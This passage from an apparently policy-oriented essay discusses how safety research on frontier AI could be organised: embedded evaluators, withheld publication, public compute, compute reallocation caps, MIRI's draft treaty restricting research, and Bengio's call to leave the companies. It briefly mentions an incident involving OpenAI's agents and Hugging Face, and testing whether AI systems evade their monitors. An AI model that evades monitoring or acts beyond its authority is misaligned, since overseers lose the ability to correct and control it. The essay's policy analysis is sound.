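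Embedded evaluators see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, METR examines the information and publishes its conclusions.

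Evaluators embedded in an AI company can study risks that researchers can't study with a university model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can study by downloading weights. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument.

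The public has to trust the few people the company has let in. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, and the arrangement is voluntary. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such schemes may achieve little if companies give evaluators too few resources or ignore their findings when making decisions.

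Embedded evaluation suits academics who can take leave from teaching and accept limits on what they publish. It suits doctoral students less well, because they need results they can publish and others can repeat.

### Delayed or withheld publication

The group with the cheaper training method could wait before publishing it. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else publishes the same method, a six-month delay keeps it out of general use for about 4.7 months on average. If the monthly chance is 50%, the average falls to about two months.

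The group doesn't know the chance, and its own work may be the best evidence that the method was within reach. Withholding also prevents other researchers from finding errors and leaves students with nothing to show employers. A dated cryptographic fingerprint of the paper could later prove who had the result first without revealing it, but it wouldn't help a student who needs a job this year. If a company hires the students, it may get the method while other researchers still don't have it.

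Partial publication often makes more sense. A group can report a safety finding in enough detail for others to check it, while leaving out a training trick that the finding doesn't depend on. This doesn't work when the finding is the trick itself, or when other researchers need the trick to repeat the experiment.

### Public computing power for safety research

Governments could reserve time on public supercomputers for safety experiments. Even a modest amount would help. For example, running each of the four conditions in *Alignment Pretraining* five times instead of once would cost about $800,000, at $40,000 a run. A funder could also require the data and checkpoints to be public, so that many researchers could use the same runs.

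Someone would still have to decide what counts as safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have qualified in 2017, and it later made chatbots much more useful. A committee could favour experiments whose results have little commercial value, such as tests of whether a safeguard fails, but it would sometimes guess wrong. Reserved time also does little good if the programme can't keep the engineers who know how to run large experiments.

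### Making companies publish their safety work

Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, propose requiring companies to publish, with limited exceptions, all the code and outputs from the 25% of computation that the August 2026 plan sets aside for safety. Auditors would enforce publication and wouldn't need to judge whether each experiment was really about safety. A company that used this computation to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

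With another 70% set aside for outside customers, companies would have 5% left for everything else. For a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025, that 5% would equal about 87,000 H100s, nearly 40 times what Marin had for its largest run. So a company could still do a lot of secret capability research, though far less than now. Compulsory publication would also spread any safety technique that improved capabilities, including to developers who don't take the same precautions.

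In November, two of the same researchers proposed a plan that depends less on publishing research, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would disclose how they divide their computation, an auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then move some computation away from capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. But capability research is again hard to define. They include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and admit that they can't define this crisply.

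Other proposals would publish much more. One option in *AI 2040 transparency plan* would make nearly all the algorithms, code and documentation from frontier projects public, but keep the weights and much of the training data inside data centres. Academics would no longer have to guess what companies already know. However, as *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out, this would make it much easier to start a frontier company, because a newcomer with enough money for chips would already have the algorithms and code. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes the milder recommendation that employees press companies to share general scientific information again, as OpenAI did in 2020 with GPT-3's design and training recipe.

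### Restricting the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants less capability research and less publication of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft under which countries would limit large training runs and some of the research behind them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Larger runs would need supervision and could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal unless an international body granted an exemption.

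| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^22 | Supervised |
| One model from *Deep Ignorance* | 2.3 × 10^22 | Supervised |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |
| Marin's largest model | 2.5 × 10^24 | Banned without an exemption |

The draft restricts these kinds of research:

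- methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation needed to develop it
- ways of training across many sites that would let developers avoid monitored facilities, or that are designed to get around the limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled (monitored by governments). Academics could not do, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others collaborate on it. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal and encouraged. The fivefold saving in the second test case would almost certainly be restricted, but a 10% improvement might not be. An alternative wording, *Article VIII* on the website of a book by two MIRI leaders,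 would restrict any improvement in the efficiency of frontier methods and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning.

Governments would impose penalties, and officials could interview people who had worked on restricted or closely related topics and keep track of their jobs. In the other version, *Article IX* also lets officials keep track of where these people are. A foreign government could therefore question a university researcher about ordinary work, even if the researcher had never broken a rule.

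The draft concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defends it on the grounds that a limit on computation won't hold if methods keep improving. If better methods keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, then after five years about 4 × 10^21 FLOP would do what takes 10^24 now, and 16 H100s could supply that in roughly three days. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they could hardly watch every cluster of 16 chips.

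The obvious objection is that these controls could restrict academic freedom. Researchers often don't know whether an idea will make training cheaper until they have tried it, and the office could later move the line between controlled and prohibited work. Under the draft, researchers could report accidental discoveries through a secure system, but cautious academics might still avoid related subjects, including safety questions that involve training models. American law is also unsettled. Since 1946 the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

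Enforcement would be difficult too. By the draft's estimate, leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments might keep track of the first group, but a few people with ordinary computers could develop a new approach unnoticed. FlashAttention needed the equivalent of only eight A100 chips, which is below the draft's threshold for registration. Scher (2025), who presents MIRI's proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Countries outside the agreement could also continue the research, although the draft would restrict their supply of chips.

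The two approaches rest on different assumptions about why people do capability research. A company wants an advantage over its rivals, so making it publish removes much of the reward. For an academic, publication is the reward, so the AI Futures Project's rule would not discourage a university from publishing a cheaper training method. MIRI's rule would, but it would require policing thousands of people whose work may never matter. The two approaches could also be used in sequence. Larsen and Dean describe the delay from their plan as time to prepare a more durable policy, and they name MIRI's agreement as one candidate.

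### Bengio's call to leave the companies

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Bengio appeals to researchers inside those companies. He argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but asks them to consider whether they want to be part of the effort.

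Bengio offers LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, as one alternative. The governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work in October. Fortune (2026) describes his plan for a core model that has no goals of its own, only makes honest predictions, and could act as an independent check on more powerful systems. Critics cited in 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) think the model may arrive too late, because frontier capabilities advance quickly and are expensive to match.

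Other non-profits attract people too. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explains a move to METR, where a former insider can still examine frontier systems. A university usually can't offer that access or a company salary, but it can offer independence from shareholders and the freedom to publish. Former employees may still have to keep their old employer's secrets, though.

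Whether a researcher helps by leaving a company depends on who takes over the job. If the company finds an equally careful replacement, it loses little and outside research gains. If it doesn't, the most advanced models get less scrutiny. The type of research also matters. Interpretability researchers can do most of their work on open models, so they lose less by moving to a university than people who test whether the newest systems can evade their monitors.
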